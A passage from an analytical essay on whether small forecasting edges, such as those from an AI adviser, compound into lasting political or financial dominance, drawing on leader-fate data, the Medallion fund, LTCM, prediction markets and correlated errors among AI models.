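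The theorem has exceptions. Bold play may not be best when the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune, or when the size of a stake is limited in some ways. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) covers a game in which both players choose their stakes and betting more improves the chance of winning the round. Bold play can still be the disadvantaged player's best strategy against a timid opponent, but only under certain mathematical conditions.

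B must also be able to force the big contest. It might bring down the government to get an early election, or turn a dispute over one ministry into a referendum on the constitution. A would prefer many small contests, such as a hundred committee votes. Constitutions that stagger elections and divide powers make B's gamble harder, but they also create the long series of such contests in which a slight edge is most useful.

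Leaders in danger sometimes gamble in this way. In *Which Way Out?* (2008), the political scientist Hein Goemans cites his earlier finding that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realized they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them once out of power. A leader who already expects prison or death has little more to fear from a larger defeat. Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 began when he sent soldiers across the border after Ugandan mutineers. Contemporaries thought he mainly wanted to deal with the threat from his own army. Tanzanian forces overthrew him the following year.

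Among the leaders Goemans studied, those who started an international conflict were less likely to lose office by force, while those who lost a war or crisis were more likely to. Winning had surprisingly little effect. A's adviser should therefore expect B to become harder to predict as it weakens, because forecasts based on how B behaved when it was cautious may no longer apply.

### What a small risk of ruin costs

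Some decisions can end an actor's part in the contest whatever its reserves. A leader might, for example, order the arrest of a general whose troops then refuse to allow it. If each decision carries a risk $d$ of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of surviving $n$ decisions is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

At 2% per decision, 36% of actors survive 50 decisions. At 1%, 61% do.

Small advantages take many decisions to add up, so even a low risk of ruin at each decision can stop them from accumulating. A low-case faction betting at the Kelly stake typically takes 216 decisions to double its resources. With a 2% risk of ruin each time, only about one such faction in 80 would survive that long. A high-case faction needs 17 decisions, and 71% would survive at the same risk.

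An adviser could help A win more often or avoid ruin. The next table gives the chance that A survives 101 decisions and wins most of them, assuming its ordinary wins and its risk of ruin are unrelated.

| Success rate | 2% risk of ruin per decision | 1% risk of ruin per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 18% |
| 54% (low case) | 10% | 29% |
| 64% (high case) | 13% | 36% |

A faction with no edge and a 1% risk of ruin does better than a high-case faction with a 2% risk, so foresight that only avoids disasters can be worth more than foresight that wins gains. This holds only when the risk is substantial. If the risk is 0.1% per decision, halving it raises a low-case faction's chance from 71% to 75%, while a 64% success rate would raise that chance to 90%.

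The foresight needed to halve the risk of ruin can look trivial in a forecasting test. Suppose that 20 of A's next 1,000 decisions would be fatal, and the adviser marks 100 of the 1,000 as dangerous, including ten of the fatal ones. If A can safely decline all 100, it halves its risk. The adviser has in effect forecast a 10% chance of ruin for each marked decision and 1.1% for each of the rest. Its Brier score is only 0.0007 better than that of an analyst who always answers 2%, which is less than half the lead that corresponds to winning 54% of even bets.

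Acting on such warnings takes patience, because nine of every ten marked decisions would have turned out fine. A's leader may stop listening after the fifth false alarm. Declining to act can also be dangerous, since a government that never confronts a disloyal general may fall to him later. A can't check the adviser's warnings against its own fatal decisions, because it would not survive the first one, so it has to learn from other people's defeats.

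### What happens to leaders and plotters who lose

The most systematic evidence on those defeats comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders whose version 4.1 runs through 2015. Goemans used data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He separated regular exits, such as electoral defeats and retirements, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations, and recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office.

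| Fate within a year | Regular exit | Irregular exit |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile | 8% for all three punishments | 41% |
| Prison or house arrest | (included above) | 22% |
| Death | (included above) | 18% |

If every punishment meant ruin and the risk were the same each time, a contender could expect to be ruined at about the twelfth or thirteenth regular defeat, but usually at the first irregular one. Outcomes were harsher still for the first generation of leaders in independent sub-Saharan Africa. Powell and Chacha found that before the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, every one of these leaders who lost power in a coup had ended up dead, in prison or in exile.

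However, leaders often recover from exile. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Of the 53 who returned home, 58% regained some public office and 19%, about ten people, led the country again. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus, ousted by a coup in 1974, put his case to the UN Security Council and was back as president within five months. Pascal Lissouba of the Republic of the Congo hoped for more than 22 years to return, but died in France.

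Combining the two datasets, which cover different periods, suggests that only 4–5% of leaders who lose office irregularly go into exile and later lead their country again. Others may regain power after prison or after no punishment at all, so the overall chance of leading again is higher. Those who returned from exile did so after an average of 2,416 days (about 6.6 years), and over 70% of them had their home government's permission. The people who defeated a leader, or their successors, therefore often decide whether that leader can try again.

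Archigos follows people who held power, so it leaves out plotters who never got it. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 477 military coups and coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 248 failed. Failed plotters risk prison, exile or execution, and autocrats who survive a coup attempt tend to purge senior ministers as well. But some failed plotters gain power later. Hugo Chávez went to prison after leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. Successful plotters aren't always safe either. After the 1968 coup in Iraq, the new president forced out General Hardan al-Tikriti, one of its leaders, and an assassin later killed him in Kuwait.

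A faction can also survive the ruin of its leader. If A's leader loses an election and retires, A can choose another and keep its adviser, members and money. After a failed coup, it may lose all of them at once. A slight edge therefore has the best chance to accumulate where losers stay free and can compete again, although B can recover there too. Where the first serious defeat ends in exile or death, few contenders make enough decisions for a 54% success rate to show in their results, and whoever remains in power may have been lucky.

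## What quantitative trading shows about small edges

A trading firm can make more bets in a week than a politician makes in a career, and it often learns within days whether each one paid off. If small advantages add up to large results anywhere, they should in trading.

### The Medallion fund

The mathematician James Simons began looking for patterns in currency prices in 1978. His first successes came from the simple rule of buying a currency once it had fallen far enough below its recent average. According to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a colleague persuaded him a decade later to let an algorithm find the patterns, and to trade on them even when nobody understood why they worked. Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, runs the Medallion fund.

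Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman wrote in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and about 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund never had a losing year before fees. The blog Of Dollars and Data gives slightly lower figures for 1988–2021, 62% before fees and 37% after.

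The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020) that $100 growing at the fund's rate before fees would have become about $399 million by the end of 2018. Nobody could have earned that, because Renaissance pays out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. Larger trades would move prices against it. At the same rate, $10 billion would have grown to more than $100 trillion in 19 years. Medallion's edge compounded while the fund was small and then produced a very large income. The Economist puts the fund's trading profits at $100 billion since 1988, most of which went to employees.

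The best-known figure about the fund is also the least certain. Robert Mercer, who later helped run Renaissance, supposedly said that the fund was "100 percent right 50.75 percent of the time". Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021) includes the remark among its quotations from Zuckerman's book. Institutional Investor reports only that Mercer allegedly said this to a friend, and Renaissance declined to comment.

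The returns have better support, though outsiders can't fully check them. Zuckerman spent years interviewing Simons, his colleagues and his rivals, according to InvestmentNews' *What The Man Who Solved the Market teaches about quantitative investing*. AIER, an American economic research institute, still finds it mysterious how Zuckerman obtained the numbers, because the fund has been closed to outside investors since 2005 and only regulators and auditors have had access to its books.

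A hit rate of 50.75% could produce returns of roughly this size with enough borrowing. Zuckerman reports that Medallion typically held about $12.50 of investments for every dollar of its own, and sometimes more than $20. Suppose that each position gains or loses 2% and that the fund replaces all of them every two trading days. If it is right 50.75% of the time, it earns an average of 0.03% per position. Over the 126 rounds in a year that comes to 3.8%, or 47% with $12.50 invested per dollar, before costs. The 2% and the two days are invented, but Medallion did hold thousands of positions at once, most for days or a couple of weeks.

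### Why the number of bets matters so much

In 1989 Richard Grinold stated what investors call the fundamental law of active management:

$$\text{IR} = \text{IC} \times \sqrt{N}.$$

IR, the information ratio, is an investor's average gain over a benchmark divided by how much that gain typically varies. IC, the information coefficient, measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and results. $N$ is the number of independent bets in the period, usually a year.

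For bets at even odds, the law gives the ratio of the expected lead to the effect of luck, as in the contests between factions A and B. An investor who wins 54% of the time has a skill of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, so the ratio is $0.08\sqrt{N}$.

| Independent bets a year | Right 50.75% of the time | 54% (low case) | 64% (high case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
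| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 28,000 | 2.5 | 13 | 47 |

An investor whose ratio of gains to risk is 0.25 has many losing years, while one with a ratio of 2.5 loses money in fewer than one year in a hundred. Making a hundred times as many bets improves the ratio as much as a tenfold increase in skill. A firm that makes 28,000 independent bets a year and is right 50.75% of the time can therefore do as well, relative to its risk, as one that makes 1,000 and is right 54% of the time. Borrowing doesn't change the ratio, because it increases gains and risk together.

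The bottom right of the table is too good to be true. Grinold's formula treats skill as constant, but a method may work well one month and badly the next, and a bad month affects every bet at once. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* argues that a better estimate divides average skill by how much skill varies. AlphaFocusIR's *The generalized fundamental law of active management* combines the two effects:

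$$\text{IR} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(1-\mu^2-\sigma^2)/N + \sigma^2}},$$

where $\mu$ is average skill and $\sigma$ is its variation from one period to the next. If both are 0.08, ten bets still give a ratio of 0.25, but 1,000 bets give 0.93 instead of 2.5, and no number of bets can raise it above about 1. Quantitative funds with similar methods learned how much this matters in August 2007, when many of them lost money together.

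### Edges that fade

Profitable trades attract money until they stop being profitable. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* expresses doubt that anyone beats the market over short horizons for long. The three decades of success of Renaissance's Medallion fund are evidence against that as a general rule, but Renaissance could not extend that success to larger sums. In Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, Cornell describes the returns of the firm's funds for outside investors as "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion". Renaissance's reputation and experience were not enough to reproduce Medallion's edge in those funds.

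Medallion's limit also qualifies Blume and Easley's result that an accurate trader eventually owns nearly everything. The fund ran out of investments it could make at a favorable price, so its owners had to spend the profits elsewhere, including on politics. Mercer became a prominent backer of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Simons gave heavily to the Democrats.

### How borrowing destroyed Long-Term Capital Management

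Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that looked for pairs of similar securities with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper security in each pair and bet against the more expensive one, expecting the gap to close. Two of its partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1997.

The gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make them worth pursuing. In early 1998 it held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the assets wipes out the fund. Russia defaulted on some of its debt that August, and investors rushed into the safest securities. The gaps LTCM had expected to close widened, and it lost most of its capital within weeks. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 financial firms to put in about $3.6 billion. The firms had their money back by early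 2000, but LTCM's partners had already lost control of the fund.

Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance, said that "LTCM's basic error was believing its models were truth", whereas Renaissance thought its own models captured only some aspects of reality. Working for the more successful firm may have biased him, but his explanation is consistent with the mathematics of bet sizing, since traders who overestimate their edge can bet so much that they turn growth into loss. Renaissance's Medallion fund also borrowed heavily, but its positions were brief and varied, while many of LTCM's needed months to pay off and depended on investors staying calm.

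### Judging skill from the winners

Luck is very unlikely to explain Medallion's record, because a fund with an even chance of making money each year would have 31 profitable years in a row only about once in two billion attempts. But people study Medallion because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to firms with an edge. Most of its imitators have had no books written about them, and Institutional Investor notes that imitators have failed.

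Prediction markets give a fuller view because researchers can also examine the losers' trades. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket, worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Users who did well one month tended to do somewhat better the next, but the researchers warn that this may be due to how the sample was selected rather than skill.

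Another study tested whether accounts did better than they would have if the direction of their trades had been random. The Block's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority* reports that only 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners, and that this group included 12% of the top earners. CryptoRank, apparently describing the same study, reports that about 29% of users were lucky winners, which would be roughly nine for every skilled one.

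Making money also requires more than being right. The Edge Singapore describes research by Della Vedova in which ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but lost tens of millions of dollars, because they bought late and at bad prices. Bots as a group made money by trading earlier, although most individual bots lost money. In Built This Week's *Can AI actually beat prediction markets* (2026), the developer Jordan Metzner says his bot won 66% of its bets and still lost money after fees. For example, a trader who pays 70 cents each for contracts that pay a dollar if they win, and wins 66% of the time, loses an average of 4 cents per contract.

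### AI forecasters in the markets

Theo Summer, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Astral Codex Ten gives the total as $2 million, based on Summer's own account.

The money doubled nearly 16 times, or about once every two weeks. At even odds and with ideal stakes, someone who won 64% of their bets would need about 275 successive bets to do this, and someone who won 54% would need about 3,400. AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so even 3,400 bets is not absurd.

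Luck could also have turned $35 into $1.9 million. If every bet is at fair odds, the chance of this is at most 1 in 54,000, however someone stakes the money. If a million people tried, about 18 might succeed. Kalshi says people have opened more than 30 million accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026), but few of them would have kept staking their winnings like this. Preseen's strong results in forecasting tournaments make skill more likely. They include first place in Metaculus's finance tournament, ahead of every human entrant.

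Astral Codex Ten asked Summer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which it rounded up to 100,000, to reach about $200 billion. He said no, because his AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. His cofounder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate markets like Kalshi soon. Summer's gains compounded quickly while his stake was small and then hit a limit, as Medallion's did.

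People can make similar sums without AI. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026. Almost half came from one bet, so his total is weaker evidence of skill than the same profit spread over hundreds of bets would be.

FutureSearch's best-known result comes from a paper portfolio, which tracks what trades would have earned without making them. In August 2025 the company's system forecast the revenue, margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The computing cost at least $10,000, and FutureSearch estimates that expert analysts would have needed at least 1,000 hours. It then simulated buying the companies that looked most undervalued and betting equal amounts against those that looked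 most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had gained 26.6%, compared with 16.9% for the index, according to the company's own figures in *Forecast*.

FutureSearch also reports a Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe investment, relative to risk) of 3.1. If daily results are independent, luck alone would produce a ratio that high over nine months less than 1% of the time. That is good evidence, but it comes from one set of forecasts made on one date, and a single market trend could have helped many of the positions at once. Real trading would also have costs. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* states that the company's separate Kalshi portfolio is simulated too.

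In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says that most AI systems making money on Polymarket don't predict the future any better than others. They profit by quoting prices to other traders, exploiting price differences or reacting first to news. FutureSearch has made hundreds of forecasting trades of its own, but he says that with so few trades its profits fluctuate wildly. He also says that a hedge fund that had found a way to profit from better forecasts would keep it secret. Famous winners may therefore make profitable forecasting look more common than it is, although secrecy hides some of the real cases.

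Little of this trading concerns politics. Kalshi puts its political trading at more than $8 billion a year out of over $1 trillion, or less than 1%. About 90% of its volume comes from sports, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* According to Astral Codex Ten's tentative judgment, the best bots are very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

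### How politics differs from a market

| | Quantitative trading | A contest between factions A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | Thousands at once | Perhaps 25 important ones a year |
| Feedback | Often within days | Often after months or years |
| Size of stake | A tiny share of the fund | Sometimes the leader's office |
| Exit | Sell, if someone will buy | Retreat, usually in public |
| Opponents | Seldom know who is betting against them | Know, and remember |

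With 25 independent decisions a year, Grinold's formula gives faction A a ratio of 0.4 in the low case and 1.4 in the high case. A trader with the same edge as the low-case faction could reach a ratio of 2.5 by making a thousand bets in a year, but the faction would need 40 years to make that many decisions. Its edge may be more than five times the one reported for Medallion, but it has far too few chances to use it. In the high case, the faction's ratio would be good by most investors' standards.

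Slow feedback makes it harder to know whether an edge exists or has disappeared. A needs about 625 low-case decisions, or 25 years, for its expected lead to be twice the typical effect of luck. A fund that is right 50.75% of the time needs nearly 18,000 bets to reach the same ratio, but at 28,000 bets a year that takes under eight months. The fund can then drop a method that has stopped working, whereas A may change leaders several times before it finds out. Quick results also let a trader reuse the same money. FutureSearch's *Polymarket forecasting tutorial* favors a small edge that pays next week over a large one that pays in a year. A 2% gain every week, reinvested, comes to 180% a year.

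A fund can also choose the size of each bet almost freely. A faction often can't, and to compete it may have to do something like borrowing, such as promising several allies ministries that it will control only if it wins. If it loses the vote, it can lose those allies too, much as LTCM's losses used up its own money, which was small compared with its debts.

Traders can sell when they change their minds. On Kalshi, for example, buyers can leave a position before the outcome is known (Sports Illustrated, *What Is Kalshi?*). But once A has announced a confidence vote, it can withdraw only by admitting that it expects to lose. This difference shrinks in a panic. LTCM, for example, could not sell its positions quickly without pushing prices further against itself.

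Traders on an exchange rarely know who is on the other side of a trade, and may have other reasons for trading. B knows who is trying to defeat its budget. It can bargain or change the question before the vote, and will become suspicious if A always seems to know what is coming. But bad forecasters lose money quickly in markets, and thousands of skilled people compete to exploit every mistake. Few people can compete for a seat on the budget committee, so A may find larger and longer-lasting mistakes to exploit in politics than Renaissance finds in share prices.

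## Errors shared across decisions that rely on one model

In the low case, faction A needs about 420 decisions to be 95% sure of winning more than it loses, assuming the decisions are independent. They may not be if one adviser informs them all. Suppose the adviser believes that B's leader will always compromise to avoid an election. That belief affects its forecasts about the budget, the confidence vote and the choice of ministers, so if the belief is wrong, A may lose all three.

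Suppose the belief has an 80% chance of being true. A wins 60% of its decisions if the belief is true and 30% if it is false, so its overall success rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. Over 1,000 decisions, A will win either about 600 or about 300. Its chance of winning most of them is about 80%, and more decisions won't raise that chance. If the decisions were independent, each with a 54% chance of success, A would win most of them 99% of the time.

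Shared errors also make a landslide more likely. If A needed 600 wins to dominate its rivals, it would get them less than 0.01% of the time with independent decisions, but about 40% of the time with the shared belief. Anyone guarding against seizures of power should therefore not be reassured that A's decisions succeed or fail together.

### The effective number of decisions

The effective number of decisions is how many independent decisions would carry as much information as a given number of correlated ones. To derive it, score each decision 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let $v$ be the variance of one score and $r$ the average correlation between two of them. The variance of the total of $n$ scores is the sum of the $n$ separate variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances between pairs, which average $rv$ each:

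$$nv + n(n-1)rv = nv\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of A's observed success rate. For $m$ independent decisions, that variance would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

When A's decisions all rely on the belief about B's leader, A wins both of any two decisions with probability 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.306. If the decisions were independent, this probability would be 0.54² = 0.292. Dividing the difference by the variance of one score, 0.54 × 0.46, gives a correlation of about 0.058. A's 1,000 decisions are therefore equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

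| Correlation ($r$) | 25 decisions count as | 1,000 decisions count as | Upper limit | A wins most of 1,000, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,000 | none | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 91 | 100 | 78% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 57% | 74% |

The last two columns assume that results follow a bell curve. The belief about B's leader produces two clusters instead, so A's chance in that case is 80%, not the 63% that a bell curve would give. The effective number measures how widely results vary but not the shape of their distribution.

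A small correlation between errors does the most harm to actors that rely on many decisions. At $r = 0.05$, the effective number of independent decisions falls by about half for a faction making 25 decisions a year and by 98% for a trader making 1,000 bets. The $N$ in Grinold's law is the number of independent bets, so the trader's record would be no steadier than that of someone who made 20 independent bets.

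Correlation also lowers the amount A should risk. If several decisions are pending at once, the ideal stake on each is roughly the Kelly stake divided by $1+(n-1)r$. For ten low-case decisions with a correlation of 0.2, that is 8% divided by 2.8, or 2.9%. A faction that staked 8% on each would risk nearly three times the ideal amount, and its resources would shrink over time.

### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

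A could consult several models in the hope that they won't all be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

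Random choice is a weak baseline, because people and models alike tend to pick certain wrong answers. Comparing the models with each other gives stronger evidence of shared errors. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

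Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, yet mistakes still overlapped more among the more accurate models. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Both studies used exam questions and models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their results can't be used to estimate how often today's models would misjudge the same army. Still, they give A a reason to doubt that buying the second-best model will protect it from the best model's errors.

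Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Had the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left without one. Five or six firms ranking at random would exclude about 20%, so by this measure the 20 models provided only as much variety as five or six random rankings. Some of the models' agreement was probably correct, since every firm should reject a weak applicant.

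Forecasting tournaments are closer to A's situation. In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, Metaculus combined the leading bots into teams of different sizes. The top two bots did better together than the best one alone. Teams of up to ten did about as well, and larger teams did worse. Shared errors would produce a plateau like this. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $c$, averaging $n$ of them leaves

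$$c + \frac{1-c}{n}$$

of the original error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, two forecasters leave 80% and ten leave 64%, and no number can leave less than 60%. The decline beyond ten probably has a simpler cause, which is that each added bot was weaker than the last.

The ten best-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model from OpenAI, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. The 11th-place bot's maker included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

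### When a better model makes decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. This can happen in ordinary times, without the kind of sudden shock that people usually fear.

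In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. Suppose two ministries under A's control do this with three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to A. Each ministry's own ranking is exactly right half the time and random otherwise. Both ministries could instead use a single ranking from a computer program, which is exactly right 53% of the time and random otherwise.

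If both ministries use their own rankings, the two people they hire have an average combined value of 12.71, compared with 12.65 if both use the program. When the program ranks candidates badly, both ministries rely on the same errors, but if they use separate rankings, one may still find the best candidate after the other has missed them. Yet each ministry gets a slightly better recruit by using the program, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, a program with these effects exists no matter how accurate the private rankings are.

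The loss in this example is only half a percent, and Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms did worst when they shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, better when they had separate estimates, and best when they all used the average of those separate estimates. So one shared system can beat many separate ones if it pools their information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of a hiring market.

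These results concern the average quality of many decisions, but a faction also has to survive runs of bad outcomes. A shared model can leave the average almost unchanged and still make A much more likely to lose everything at once.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007 bought shares their models favored and bet equal amounts against shares their models disfavored, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Such portfolios typically held several hundred positions.

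The funds were less varied than they seemed. According to Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, funds using similar methods studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform expensive ones. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk.

The funds kept their trading records secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. In the version with borrowing, the two kinds of bet together totaled $8 for every dollar of capital.

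| Date | Strategy without borrowing | With borrowing | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday, August 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

By Thursday evening, the version with borrowing had lost about a quarter of its capital. According to press reports, real funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. A major Renaissance fund was down 8.7%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that extreme should practically never happen, so the risk estimates must have been wrong.

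Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its selling moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions to limit risk, which moved prices further. On Friday, the selling eased and prices largely recovered.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to trace how the trouble started. They found signs of selling throughout July, a burst between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on August 1st, and a longer one from the opening of trading to 1 p.m. on August 6th. Traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have pulled back from August 8th. The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo urge readers to be skeptical. They had first assumed that people inside the affected firms knew what had happened, but came to doubt that even those people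 understood the wider situation.

The rebound suggests the funds' models may have been right about what the shares were worth. The funds lost because others had acted on the same advice and had to back out. Something similar could happen to A if all its allies followed one adviser into supporting the same bill. If one ally dropped out for its own reasons, the others would be weakened and might drop out too.

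August 2007 also shows that correlation can jump. If a fund holds 500 positions with an average correlation of 0.001, they count as 334 independent positions. If the correlation then rises to 0.05, they count as 19, and the fund's results typically swing about four times as much.

### Ways to lower the correlation, and what they cost

A can use different models for different decisions. Suppose it divides 1,000 decisions equally among four models. If the correlation is 0.05 between decisions that share a model and 0.03 between the rest, the effective number of independent decisions rises from 20 to 28. If the models had no errors in common, it would rise to 74. But three of the four models are presumably less accurate than the best one, which would lower A's success rate. With an effective number of 28, A needs a success rate of at least about 53.4% for its results to be as reliable as they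 were with one model at 54%.

A different remedy is to ask all four models about every decision and average their answers. This should make each forecast more accurate, as it did in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, but any mistake that all four models share still affects every decision.

Using different data for different forecasts can remove mistakes that would remain if only the models differed. For example, A might base some forecasts on national polls and others on reports from its local organizers. But Hedden and Raghavan note that it is expensive to collect and clean data and build models, and each new source may add little to the others.

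People can also object to the model's forecasts, but their errors are correlated too, because they share a culture and much of their information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Dissent is most useful if A's staff write down their own views before seeing the model's forecast, but this takes time. If staff can overrule the model, they will sometimes block good advice.

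Correcting false beliefs quickly may help most. Suppose A replaced its belief about B's leader every 20 decisions with a fresh one that again had an 80% chance of being true. Its 1,000 decisions would then count as about 476 independent decisions instead of 17. But it is hard to know when a belief is false. If A dropped a belief after three or fewer wins in ten decisions, it would catch 65% of false beliefs and discard 5% of true ones. Dropping a belief after eight or fewer wins in 20 would catch 89% and discard 6%, but at 25 important decisions a year A would have to wait almost ten months. Reacting to losses can also be a mistake. Funds that cut their positions on August 8th and 9th made the losses worse and missed part of Friday's recovery.

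### Estimating the correlation from past decisions

If decisions are correlated, A's success rate will vary more from one batch to the next than luck alone would allow. An assessor can sort past decisions into batches of $m$ that relied on the same belief or fell in the same period, and find the variance $V$ of the success rate across batches. If $p$ is the overall success rate, the correlation within a batch is approximately

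$$r = \frac{1}{m-1}\left(\frac{mV}{p(1-p)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose A has made 200 decisions in eight batches of 25 and won 54% of them. Luck alone would typically give the batches' success rates a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 14 points, the estimated correlation $r$ is 0.04. But independent decisions would vary at least that much about one time in 18, and the record is compatible with any correlation from 0 to about 0.3. The assessor should also look at decisions made without the adviser, because a recession or a scandal can make a faction lose repeatedly whatever model it uses.

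Forecasts provide more data than decisions do. To find out whether a second adviser would add much variety, the assessor can put the same new yes-or-no questions to both and, once the outcomes are known, use a formula that Goel and colleagues build on:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both advisers got right or both got wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each adviser is right 80% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. An observed share of 84% then gives a $k$ of 0.5. When the advisers are equally accurate, as here, $k$ is the correlation between their errors.

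A record from calm years can still be misleading. Khandani and Lo found that the events of August 1998, when Russia's default hit Long-Term Capital Management, had little or no effect on the profits of their simulated strategy. In 2007, the same strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days because of trouble that apparently began outside the stock market.

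## Whether rivals let political gains accumulate

Kelly betting assumes that an opponent accepts every bet and that winnings can be staked again. In politics, both depend on what other people do. A faction that wins control of judicial appointments may find its next legal dispute easier to win, because its own judges will hear the case. But everyone it has beaten may also join forces against it.

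### How a ruler becomes secure

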